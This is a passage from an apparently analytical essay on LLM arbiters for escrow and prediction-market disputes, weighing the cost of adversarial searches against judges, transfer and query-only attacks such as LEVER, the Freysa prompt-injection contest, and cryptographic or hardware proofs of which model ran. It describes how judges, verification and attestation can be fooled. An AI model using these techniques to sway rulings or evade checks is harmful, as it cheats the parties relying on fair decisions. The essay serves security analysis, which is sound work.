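| Private copy, cheap trials | $0.01 | $1,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Private copy, expensive trials | $5 | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Live arbiter with a bond | $500 | $50 million | 1 in 100 |

The middle row uses the $5 re-run cost from the earlier example about checkers. At that price, the contractor would do better to give up. But each trial in a search should cost far less than a single check. The contractor sets up the hardware once, processes the unchanging part of the evidence bundle once, and can often stop as soon as the model outputs the probability of each verdict, before it writes its reasons. Small specialised judges are cheaper still. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token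 bundle costs about 0.04 cents.

The assumption of one success in 100,000 is harder to defend because nobody has measured the rate for a real arbiter, but it does imply a search of plausible size. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a sequence of 20 tokens. That many queries would cost $2,560 at a cent each, while the same number of attempts at $500 each would cost $128 million.

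An unlucky contractor may need more than the average number of trials. After 100,000 trials, the contractor has a 63% chance of having found a winning statement. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 trials, which cost $3,000, or 6% of the prize. A customer with a $60 complaint could run only 6,000 trials at a cent each before spending more than the claim is worth. Small claims are therefore safer, unless the same wording works in many disputes and the attacker can spread the cost.

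In a November 2024 contest, people had to pay for each live attempt to trick Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. Anyone could send a message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The fee rose from $10 to roughly $450. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd led the model to treat its function for paying money out as one for receiving it, and the sender won about $47,000.

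Charging for attempts didn't protect the prize, but the scheme was lenient. About 195 people shared the cost, and each could read the messages that had already failed. At a flat fee of $500, the 482 attempts would have cost $241,000, about five times the prize. An attacker running a private copy of the model at a cent per attempt could have made the same number for $4.82.

### Why exact reproducibility helps the attacker

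Exact reproducibility helps an honest loser prove that a ruling was wrong, but it also helps a contractor prepare a winning statement in private. A statement that wins on the contractor's copy is certain to win on the live arbiter, as long as the rest of the evidence bundle is what the contractor expected. The contractor can spend $1,000 on the search and risk a bond only after finding a statement that wins. Every later re-run would confirm that the arbiter had worked as agreed.

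Rounding differences would offer little protection, because the contractor can keep searching until the verdict is nowhere near a tie.

Deliberate randomness helps somewhat more. The system could draw the seed after both sides have submitted their statements, then publish it so that anyone can still repeat the ruling exactly. The contractor would no longer know the outcome in advance, but could test each draft with 1,000 different seeds and submit the draft that won most often. The search would take more computation but would still be possible. Choosing the arbiter at random from several models would extend the same idea.

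Taking the majority of many runs cancels some of the benefit of a random seed, because it reduces the uncertainty that the seed adds. If a statement wins 70% of single runs, it wins a majority of 11 runs about 92% of the time.

The parties also can't repair the arbiter once they have committed to it. Suppose somebody publishes an attack on the agreed model three months into a year-long contract. New weights would have a new fingerprint, so the smart contract would reject them unless both parties agreed to the change. A contractor who intended to use the attack would refuse. The contract could let an outside group replace the model, but then both parties would have to trust that group.

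Even with everyone's consent, a repair might not work. Zingg and colleagues point out that quick fixes for a language model, such as a little extra training, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the weakness better. Retraining from scratch is the dependable fix. Developers also can't recall published weights, so attackers can keep studying the old version for as long as any contract uses it.

### Whether hiding the weights helps

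If the weights were secret, the contractor could not calculate gradients or run the exact model at home. Three kinds of attack would remain.

The first is the transfer attack, in which the contractor prepares a statement on a similar open-weight model and hopes that it works on the real one. Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that raised the scores of almost any text, even on judges that weren't used to find them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), reports that the search used a model with only 3 billion weights and that the phrases also worked on GPT-3.5. The phrases worked less well on judges that compared two texts than on judges that scored one at a time, which is mildly reassuring for a dispute with two sides.

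The survey also describes a 2025 experiment with five judges and four tasks. Attacks prepared on one open-weight model worked 50% to 63% of the time on another. Average success rates were 50% to 68% against the open-weight judges and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were also much more capable than the open-weight models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, so the lower rates may not be due to their secret weights. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same top success rate of 73.8%, adds that a plain command slightly outperformed an adaptive search on the smallest judge.

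Li, Xu and colleagues found that attacks that relied on gradients or vocabulary searches transferred poorly between models, while simple tricks such as fake reasoning transferred better. This suggests that hiding the weights protects against the most finely tuned attacks but less against good rhetoric.

The second kind of attack needs only queries. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tried to reverse a model's correct decisions by adding up to ten short comments, none of which could state a new fact. One model wrote comments that reinterpreted the facts or the question, another rejected any that introduced a fact, and the search kept those that moved the probabilities towards a reversal. With at most 100 queries per decision, the attack, called LEVER, reversed 34.7% of correct decisions for Jev and 47% to 67% for five other models that give the same fixed kind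 of answer. In earlier work, injected instructions had steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions.

This result is particularly relevant to the escrow because of the rule against new facts. If the contractor lied about the test results, the client could point to the lie, but the client would find it much harder to object to a paragraph arguing that "reliably" ordinarily means "on properly formed files". Lawyers make such arguments every day, but the contractor can test 100 versions on the judge first.

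The attackers needed Jev's probabilities to guide the search, so an arbiter that returned only its ruling would be harder to attack. But even an arbiter that returns detailed scores can be hard to attack. Li, Xu and colleagues attacked a commercial judging service from Alibaba using only queries, and at first their search did not consistently raise a flawed answer's scores. Adding long stretches of irrelevant text then moved the overall score between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length. They tried this on only one answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

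In the third kind of attack, the contractor sends the closed arbiter thousands of invented disputes, records its rulings and trains an open-weight model to imitate them. The contractor can then use the imitation's gradients to search for submissions in private, and check the best candidates with a few queries to the real arbiter. It is unclear how often this would succeed against a current arbiter. The 50% to 63% transfer rates came from models not trained to imitate the target, so a good imitation would probably do better.

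Hiding the weights is therefore of limited use if anyone can buy access to the model. Under Hall's proposal, the contract names a commercial model and publishes the prompt, so the contractor could test submissions through the provider's ordinary interface for the price of the queries. The provider might notice thousands of near-identical disputes and block the account, but a hundred queries in the style of LEVER would be easy to miss.

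The $50 million figure applies only if the contractor can't query the model at all outside a live dispute. The operator would have to keep the weights secret and refuse all practice runs, and the model would have to be different enough from public ones that attacks developed on those don't work on it. These restrictions would also prevent the parties from trying the arbiter on old disputes before agreeing to it, so neither could check its leanings.

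### Whether defenders can search first

Public weights also help defenders, which is the best reply to Buterin's argument. Before anyone signs a contract, the developer, the client and independent testers can run the same searches as an attacker, on the same weights, and then improve the prompt or choose a different model. Contracts could offer rewards for reporting attacks so that more people look for them.

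There is evidence that tuning a judge's prompt is worthwhile. Li, Xu and colleagues adjusted a prompt one component at a time, keeping the changes that best resisted a particular attack. On Mistral-7B, that attack succeeded 96% of the time against a widely used prompt and 14% of the time against the new one. They had tuned the prompt on a different model and a single pair of languages, so the improvement wasn't specific to the tuning setup. However, they did not test the new prompt against an attacker who could search for ways to defeat it, and most of the 12 defences failed that test.

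The client also has reason to test the prompt before signing because the contractor may have proposed it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that only rewords the criteria a judge applies. It reduced accuracy by up to 27.9% on questions about harmful content, while the judge still did well on the standard tests. Independent reviewers rated the altered criteria above the originals. A contractor could search for wording like this in private and offer it to the client as a neutral template.

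Defenders still have the harder job. Suppose an arbiter has 1,000 separate weaknesses and testers fix 90% of them. An attacker needs only one of the remaining 100. Testers also have to work before the dispute exists, using invented evidence, whereas the contractor searches later, with the real agreement and program and a specific client in mind. Nasr and colleagues found that training a model on known attacks protects it poorly against new ones. Training works better if it generates fresh attacks against the model as it learns, but it protects only against the kinds of attack used. Rando and colleagues observe that, after a decade of work, researchers have largely failed to solve even the more limited problem of image attacks restricted to tiny changes to each pixel. A contractor's statement has no comparable limit.

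Public weights also help the client after the contractor has submitted, because the client can delete a paragraph that contains argument but no facts, run the arbiter again and see whether the ruling changes. Wang, Chi and Jiang built a defence on this principle, in which the system accepts a changed decision only if the model also reaches it without the comments from unauthorised sources. It blocked every attack they replayed and needed at most one extra query. The defence suits a support ticket with comments from strangers better than an escrow, where the contractor is entitled to be heard and most of the evidence comes from the two parties. The parties could agree that the arbiter will read only the contract, the program and a log of test results. This would leave the contractor much less text to optimise, but neither party could explain anything that those files don't make clear.

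The client could also use the same copy to search for a winning statement. If both sides did this, the ruling might depend on which side spent more on computing. An honest client who only described the faulty imports would be at a disadvantage against a contractor who had spent $1,000 on the search.

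## Keeping the weights secret while proving the computation

Without a copy of the arbiter, the contractor could not run the $1,000 private search for a winning statement. But hiding the weights would also stop the client from re-running a suspicious ruling. The third option in Buterin's essay, a proof that secret weights produced the ruling, would prevent the search and still let the client check the result. Buterin doubted that the cryptography would be cheap enough. By November 2026 it was, at least for a ruling worth thousands of dollars, although the systems are research prototypes and each leaves a gap that matters in a dispute. His other doubt remains, because some attacks work without access to the weights.

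### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the weights, and the statement is that those weights, given the agreed prompt and the evidence bundle, produce this ruling. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect) is public and only the weights are private. In the escrow, the process would go like this:

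1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights before the parties sign, and they copy it into the smart contract. An ordinary fingerprint lets people check a file only once they have the whole file. This kind of commitment also lets the operator prove facts about the weights while keeping them hidden.
2. The operator writes the model as equations between whole numbers. For example, one equation might require a certain output to equal an input times a weight, rounded to the nearest integer. Whole numbers avoid the hardware-dependent rounding that makes ordinary re-runs differ.
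3. When a dispute arises, the operator runs the model, records all the intermediate numbers (the trace), and commits to those too.
4. The operator proves that the trace satisfies the equations. Checking them one by one would take as long as running the model, so random challenges combine them into a few equations that almost certainly fail if any of the originals does. Both sides calculate the challenges by hashing everything the operator has sent so far. The operator therefore can't know a challenge before committing to the numbers it will test.
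5. The client's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt, the evidence and the ruling. It needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

### Why matrix products are cheap to prove and other steps are not

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A verifier can use a random challenge to check the product of two matrices with far less work than it takes to multiply them.

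Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest operator presents a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say *r* = (3, 2), and calculates two things:

- *B* times *r* is (27, 37), and *A* times that is (101, 229).
- *C* times *r* is (101, 231).

The results should match, so the verifier rejects *C* if they differ. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*, a false *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Real systems make that chance negligible by repeating the check or drawing challenges from a larger set.

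Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, while this check takes 3*n*², or about 1,700 times fewer at *n* = 5,120. The client can't run the check directly on a closed model because one of the matrices holds the secret weights. Proof systems therefore use a method called sumcheck, in which the operator computes the sums. Each random challenge reduces the claim to a smaller one, until it concerns a single number calculated from the committed weights. The operator then proves that this number is consistent with the commitment.

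The steps between the matrix products are harder to prove. The model raises numbers to powers, divides by totals, picks the largest of many values and rounds nearly everything. These steps are hard to express as simple additions and multiplications, so most provers use a public table of permitted inputs and outputs and prove that every pair in the trace appears in it. The operator has to commit to each of these values and look each one up. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion lookups for a 16,384-token text in a model with 32 billion weights, or roughly 43 million per token. Steps that a graphics processor runs very quickly can therefore take up much of the time needed to prove a ruling.

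### What a proof cost in 2024 and what it costs now

Buterin's essay put the overhead of proving matrix products at less than four times the computation needed to calculate them. The other steps raised the overhead of the best complete systems to around 200 times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists two systems from the same year as Buterin's essay. ZKML took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor for a model with 13 billion weights, but neither model could have been trusted to decide a contract dispute.

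In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which made it possible to prove the computation of a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. Llama's weights are public, but the proofs hide them, so the same method could keep a closed model's weights secret.

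*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's main performance figures. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model. One H100 GPU then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary computer checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

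That speed assumes the operator proves 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17.41 tokens a second for a single request, so a 1,024-token dispute would take about a minute. This would be far too slow and expensive for every chatbot message, but it hardly matters for an arbiter. If running the model costs one cent, the proof costs less than a dollar, which is trivial beside $50,000 and under 2% of a $60 complaint. Gong and colleagues note that a provider can return an answer first and prove it later, so the operator could also wait until somebody objects.

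FlashProve's limits are a bigger problem for the escrow than its price. A request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English, and the agreement between the client and the contractor might use that up alone. Solberg explains that, by default, a proof checks one token, the most likely one to follow the supplied text. That is little use for a long answer, but it would be enough if the prompt told the arbiter to reply with just "client" or "contractor".

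A longer ruling would need an optional FlashProve mode, which checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. If the arbiter writes "Pay the contractor, less $20,000 for repairs", an operator could remove everything after "contractor" and still present a valid proof.

FlashProve has also been checked more thoroughly than most cryptographic software. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote a verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by those proofs. The faster verifier for everyday use agreed with it on every test. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so parties to a large dispute would be wise to run the slower Lean verifier too.

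No commercial arbiter uses any of this yet. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, that there are no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic as calling the work "intermediate progress".

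### Sable proves a whole reply but gradually reveals the weights

Sable, which Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai and also published in November 2026, handles longer disputes. It can prove a model's computation on texts of up to 16,384 tokens using one GPU with 96 GB of memory. Solberg tested it on three open-weight Qwen models.

| Model | Text proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
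| Qwen2.5-32B | four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds |

On Qwen2.5-32B, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices, and one covering 16,384 tokens would cost about 28 cents at the same hourly rate. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM was in 2024.

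A Sable proof covers every token the model generates and the point at which it stops, so the truncated ruling about repairs would fail. It also covers random sampling, with a seed derived from the prompt, the commitment to the weights, the sampling settings and a number that the client supplies. This prevents a contractor from opening ten genuine sessions and keeping the best ruling, which the web-session proofs allow. In the escrow, each party could commit to a random number and reveal it after submitting its evidence, and the two numbers together could fix the seed. Only one ruling would then have a valid proof. If the arbiter always chose the most likely token, the parties wouldn't need a seed.

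Sable is exact because it replaces the original model with a version that uses only integers, but the two versions' outputs sometimes differ. On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The two Qwen3 models lost up to 1.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test and 1.7 on school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

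These losses are modest for a chatbot, but an arbiter that reasons in a different style may read a contract differently. Two successive versions of Claude split differently on the Lemon complaints. The client and the contractor should therefore treat the integer version as a separate model, test it on old disputes and name it in the contract, so that the operator has to run that version for the ruling.

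The proofs are 106 to 477 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte), and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Solberg calls this an auditor's proof. The client's laptop could check it, but a smart contract couldn't, because every computer that maintains the blockchain would have to receive and check hundreds of megabytes. FlashProve's proof, at 18.78 megabytes, is still too large. The usual solution is recursion, making a short second proof that a verifier accepted the long one. Solberg has cut the hashing that such a proof would have to cover by a factor of 4.2 and built the first component, but the rest doesn't exist yet. Until it does, somebody has to check the proof off the blockchain and object if it fails.

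Sable isn't zero-knowledge, which is the more serious problem for a closed arbiter. Each proof reveals a few numbers derived from the weights, and anyone who collects enough proofs can reconstruct the model.

The leak comes from how Sable stores the weights. It encodes each column of them in a form twice as long as the original, so that a verifier can detect tampering by looking at a few random places. The encoding works like a curve through a set of points. Two points fix a straight line, and *n* points fix a curve that *n* numbers describe. Any half of the encoded column is therefore enough to calculate the whole column. A large column contains 2²² groups of four entries (about 4.2 million groups), and each proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. After *T* proofs, a collector holds on average this share of the column:

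1 − e^(−153*T*/2²²)

The share reaches one-half when *T* is about 19,000 (2²² × ln 2 / 153). At that point, the collector can recover every weight with linear algebra and begin the private search that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

Polymarket had about 250 disputes a month in early 2026. An arbiter that issued one proof per dispute would reveal its weights after about six years, but a busy commercial service could reveal its weights in a day.

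Preventing the leak requires a hiding layer, which mixes random numbers into the stored columns and masks the messages in the proof. FlashProve has such a layer, but the operator has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to proof systems of Sable's general type for only about 3% more proving work. Solberg regards each piece of a hiding layer as standard but says that combining them with Sable, which proves a model in separate chunks, needs its own security analysis. At present, Sable is therefore a good way to check an open-weight arbiter without re-running it, but it can't keep a closed model's weights secret.

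### Proving what a commercial service actually runs

Song objects that FlashProve, like ZKML and zkLLM before it, proves the computation of an integer substitute for the model that customers use. The substitute and the original can give different outputs when the text is long or two tokens are nearly tied. An honest provider would then have no valid proof for the answer it had already given. Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, works with ordinary rounding instead. The operator commits to a limit on the rounding error for each type of operation, runs the model normally and later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation stayed within those limits.

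The commitment also covers the hidden system prompt. Otherwise, the operator of a closed arbiter could tilt every ruling with a secret instruction to distrust the client. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including an altered system prompt and an altered reply. A full proof took about 570 seconds to produce, 103 times as long as generating the reply, and 10.76 seconds to check. Nobody has yet shown that the newest version of the system hides everything it is meant to.

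Checking only a sample saves work but weakens the guarantee. If an error affects a share σ of the computation, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. FlashProve-Next sets σ to one-half by default and draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. A provider that cheats on half of a pool then escapes detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so its chance of success stays negligible even over an enormous number of attempts. The guarantee does not cover a provider that cheats on slightly less than half. Lowering the threshold to one-tenth would take 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving.

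Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, which makes most of the computation wrong. Changing one word may be enough to change who wins the escrow, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. Limiting the ruling to one word wouldn't solve the problem, because the operator could instead alter a small part of the calculation behind it. FlashProve-Next could become a good check on a commercial service's general honesty, but a complete proof of an integer model is safer for a single $50,000 ruling.

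### A valid proof about a hollow model

A complete proof about secret weights shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the ruling, but it doesn't reveal what those weights are. Gong and colleagues exploit this gap in what they call the Hollow-LLM attack. A dishonest provider advertises a large model, fills it with "ghost weights" that make it behave exactly like a much smaller one, and commits to the result. The provider then runs only the small model to answer customers, and every proof is valid.

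The structure of a language model makes this surprisingly easy. Each part of a layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it. In simplified form:

output = input + *f*(input) × *W*

If the matrix *W* contains only zeros, the layer's output equals its input. A provider could add 60 such layers to a 20-layer model, call it an 80-layer model and skip the extra layers when running it. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to widen the model, for instance by making each layer several times as wide and filling the extra width with copies of the same numbers. Neither method requires training or changes the small model's answers.

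The attack doesn't break the cryptography, because the proof doesn't guarantee anything about computational effort. But people do expect that guarantee, and Gong and colleagues quote glossaries from the wallet maker Ledger and the data provider CoinGecko that describe such proofs as confirming a model's size.

How much this would hurt the client and the contractor depends on why they chose the arbiter. If they chose it because the provider advertised 400 billion weights, they could end up with a far weaker judge. If they first tried it on 100 old disputes and required a proof against the same commitment each time, then they tested the same model that will later rule, whatever its size. The provider has to cheat before publishing the commitment, so it can't swap a good model for a weaker one halfway through a contract.

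Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights, since anyone can inspect them and see that a layer contains only zeros. A provider of a closed model could offer some of the same protection by publishing one commitment to the weights at release and using it for every customer. Independent testers could then require proofs against that commitment, so that their scores applied to the same weights that decided the escrow dispute. Song similarly relies on an official commitment and published measurements instead of the number of weights. This approach would expose a weak model but not a backdoor, which is even harder to find when the weights are secret.

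### What the operator can still do

Keeping the weights secret stops the contractor from making a private copy, but the operator still has one. Any employee with access could run the private search for the contractor or sell the file. One leak is enough, and the proofs would not reveal it. A leak becomes more valuable as larger sums depend on the same arbiter. An employee might risk their job over a $200 million market but not over a $50,000 escrow.

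An operator who dislikes a ruling could also refuse to produce a proof, claim that the machine failed, and might get a different seed on the next attempt. The parties can prevent this by permanently fixing the seed for each dispute and deciding in advance what happens if no proof arrives, such as sending the case to a human jury.

A party might try to cause such a failure. Sable's integer model is undefined if an intermediate number becomes too large, and an honest operator then has nothing to prove. Solberg tried about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately strange inputs without causing a failure, but notes that an attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that causes one. A contractor who expected to lose could hide such an input in a statement to delay the case. The client could confirm that the failure was genuine if the weights were public, but would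 have to trust the operator if they were secret.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment protects the weights with hardware instead of mathematics, because other software on the machine can't read the sealed area where the model runs. The processor's signed statement of what it ran is called an attestation. For an arbiter, the process would be:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each processor and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
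2. The operator loads the arbiter's software into the sealed area, and the processor takes a fingerprint of it.
3. A separate server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the fingerprint is the approved one.
4. The model reads the evidence bundle and writes the ruling. The processor signs the ruling together with fingerprints of the software, the weights and the input.
5. The client and the contractor check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those in the smart contract.

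This adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues in which an H100 lost 2.9% of its throughput when it handled 64 requests at once, and 15.4% when it handled one. The model can use its normal arithmetic, and the evidence bundle can exceed 1,024 tokens. A signature is also small enough for a smart contract to check.

In exchange, the parties have to trust the chip maker's signing keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. They also need someone to confirm that the approved fingerprint belongs to trustworthy software, since a processor will produce a valid attestation even for a program that favours contractors.

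Physical access is the hardest problem for an arbiter. Chip makers designed these environments mainly to protect a customer's data from a cloud company's other software and staff. In the escrow, the operator is the suspect, and may own the machine and keep it in a locked room. NVIDIA's document on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the chip protects against, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

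Such attacks turned out to be fairly simple. In October 2025, academic researchers published WireTap and TEE.fail, which read the traffic between a processor and its memory through a small device that costs less than $1,000 to build. Both recovered attestation keys from Intel processors. With a stolen key, an operator can run any model on an ordinary machine and sign a statement that the agreed model ran in a sealed area. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, which relies on the main processor being genuine. An operator could therefore use such a device to forge a $50,000 ruling. Housing the hardware with a third party that has no interest in the dispute would be considerably safer, but the parties would then have to trust that third party.

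The large providers do not seem to have closed models on general sale with attestations that outsiders can check. Google's Private AI Compute comes close, because its servers receive credentials only after passing an attestation check. But noze quotes Google as saying that the check uses "internal reference values", so Google, not the user, decides what counts as the right software. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in which a security chip records each stage of a server's start-up and a key server checks the record before releasing any keys. They called it "just a sketch". Today, noze concludes, a company can show an auditor only a log, and on Amazon's Bedrock service logging is off by default.

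### Splitting the weights or publishing them later

Multi-party computation divides the weights among several servers so that none of them can read the model. To hide a weight of 7, for example, one server could hold 1,052 and another −1,045. Each number looks random on its own. If the input is 10, the servers calculate 10,520 and −10,450, which add up to the correct answer, 70.

Additions and multiplications by a public number are this simple. After the first layer, however, the intermediate numbers are also secret, and the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers or to round one. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the method's overhead to this communication. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the steps between the matrix products are the main source of difficulty.

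The method would make it harder for one employee to leak the arbiter's weights, since no single server has all of them. But whoever trained the model once had all of them, and the servers can reassemble them if they collude. Basic versions hide the weights but don't detect a dishonest server that sends a wrong number, which could change the ruling. To detect this, the parties would need a more computationally demanding version.

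Buterin has also suggested delayed publication, which needs almost no new cryptography. The operator commits to the weights, keeps them secret while the model decides disputes, and publishes them later. Anyone can then re-run the old rulings and expose any false ones. The contractor has no copy to practise on while the model is still in use.

If the operator publishes the weights after a year, the client either waits a year for certainty or risks discovering fraud long after the $50,000 is gone. A deposit from the operator could cover the loss, but it would have to cover every dispute decided before publication, which would be $5 million for 100 escrows of this size. The operator also needs a new model after each publication, and attacks developed on the old one may work on its successor if the two are similar. Companies that sell access to closed models are unlikely to publish their weights,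 so delayed publication suits a small model trained specifically to judge disputes.

The table compares the methods as they stood in late 2026.

| Method | What it proves | What it hides | Cost | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, one token that follows up to 1,024 tokens of text | The weights | 72 to 94 times the processor time of running the model; 18.78 MB per proof | The cryptography and its software, and the operator not to leak the weights |
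| Sable | A complete reply, with its sampling and stopping point | Not the weights, which about 19,000 proofs reveal | 41 to 50 times the running time on Qwen2.5-32B; proofs of 106 to 477 MiB | The cryptography and its software |
| FlashProve-Next | By default, that more than half of the computation and of the tokens followed the rules | The weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, though the security proof for the newest version is unfinished | About 103 times the running time on a very small model | The operator not to make a small change that decides the case |
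| Trusted execution environment | Which software and weights ran, according to the chip's signature | The weights and the evidence, from other software on the machine | About 3% to 15% of throughput | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
| Multi-party computation | Nothing, unless the servers use a version that detects cheating | The weights, from each server | Heavy communication between servers | The servers not to collude |
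| Delayed publication | Every past ruling, once the weights are public | The weights, until publication | A re-run for each ruling checked, and a long wait | The operator until publication, and its ability to pay for any fraud |

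## Why a correctly executed ruling can still be wrong

A valid proof that the agreed weights produced the ruling in the $50,000 escrow would not show that the client deserved to lose. The arbiter may have misread "reliably", or the contractor may have forged a test log in the evidence bundle. Researchers have mostly used prediction markets to study how often such rulings are right, since these markets offer thousands of settled questions to test models on.

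### How often models settle markets correctly

Wen and colleagues tested the cases closest to an arbiter's real work, 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that later settled. They asked five models with web access to decide each market under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and the researchers compared its majority answer with the result of UMA's process.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Gave the same answer all three times |
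|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, so their order means little. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same ruling on repeated runs far more often than the ordinary version but agreed with UMA less, so consistent rulings aren't necessarily good ones.

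Chainlink, a large supplier of oracles, tested a system built on GPT-4o on ordinary prediction markets in 2025. The system, described in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, rewrites each question with explicit dates, collects whole web pages and reasons from them to an answer. It was right on 89.3% of 1,660 settled Polymarket markets, each with more than $100,000 in trading volume. Accuracy was 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The system did best where an official source publishes the result, as with a football game. It struggled to count events or put them in order, for example when deciding whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

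*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, taking Kalshi's own decisions as the correct answers. The models all read the same material, up to ten sources per question from a search service called Exa. Individually, they were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by each model's stated confidence was right 83.43% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76.11% when the models read one another's arguments and reconsidered. The vote got 12 more questions right than the best single model, but the paper's significance tests compare the group methods only with each other, not with that model.

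The subject of a question affected the score much more than the method did. The weighted vote scored 92.9% on sports, 79.4% on politics, 66.1% on cryptocurrency and 58.0% on questions about companies. Always answering "No" would have been right on 59% of the whole set. The paper names one of its three models inconsistently, as GPT-5 nano in the methods section and GPT-4o in the results tables.

Newer models have done better on cleaner questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to settle 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 called in when they disagreed. An expert carefully checked 100 of the answers and found four errors, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system had also written the questions and kept only those that its checking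 agents rated as clear and easy to settle, whereas an arbiter can't select its disputes this way. Today's best models would probably improve on all these results, but they would still depend on the evidence they are given.

### What the percentages measure

Agreement with UMA is a poor measure of accuracy when voters may have bet on the outcome. Suppose UMA's result was wrong in 10% of the 259 markets. A model that agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time could then have been right anywhere from about 80% of the time, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to almost 100%, if it avoided them all. Some shared mistakes are likely, because the models and the voters rely on much the same news reports.

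Some of those markets may never have reached a vote, because Wen and colleagues included any settled market with at least one objection, and UMA's voters decide only after a second objection. Wen and colleagues also don't give the share of markets that settled as "No". If it was around 70%, as in the set that Bosse and colleagues used, a program that always answered "No" would have done about as well as the weakest of the five models.

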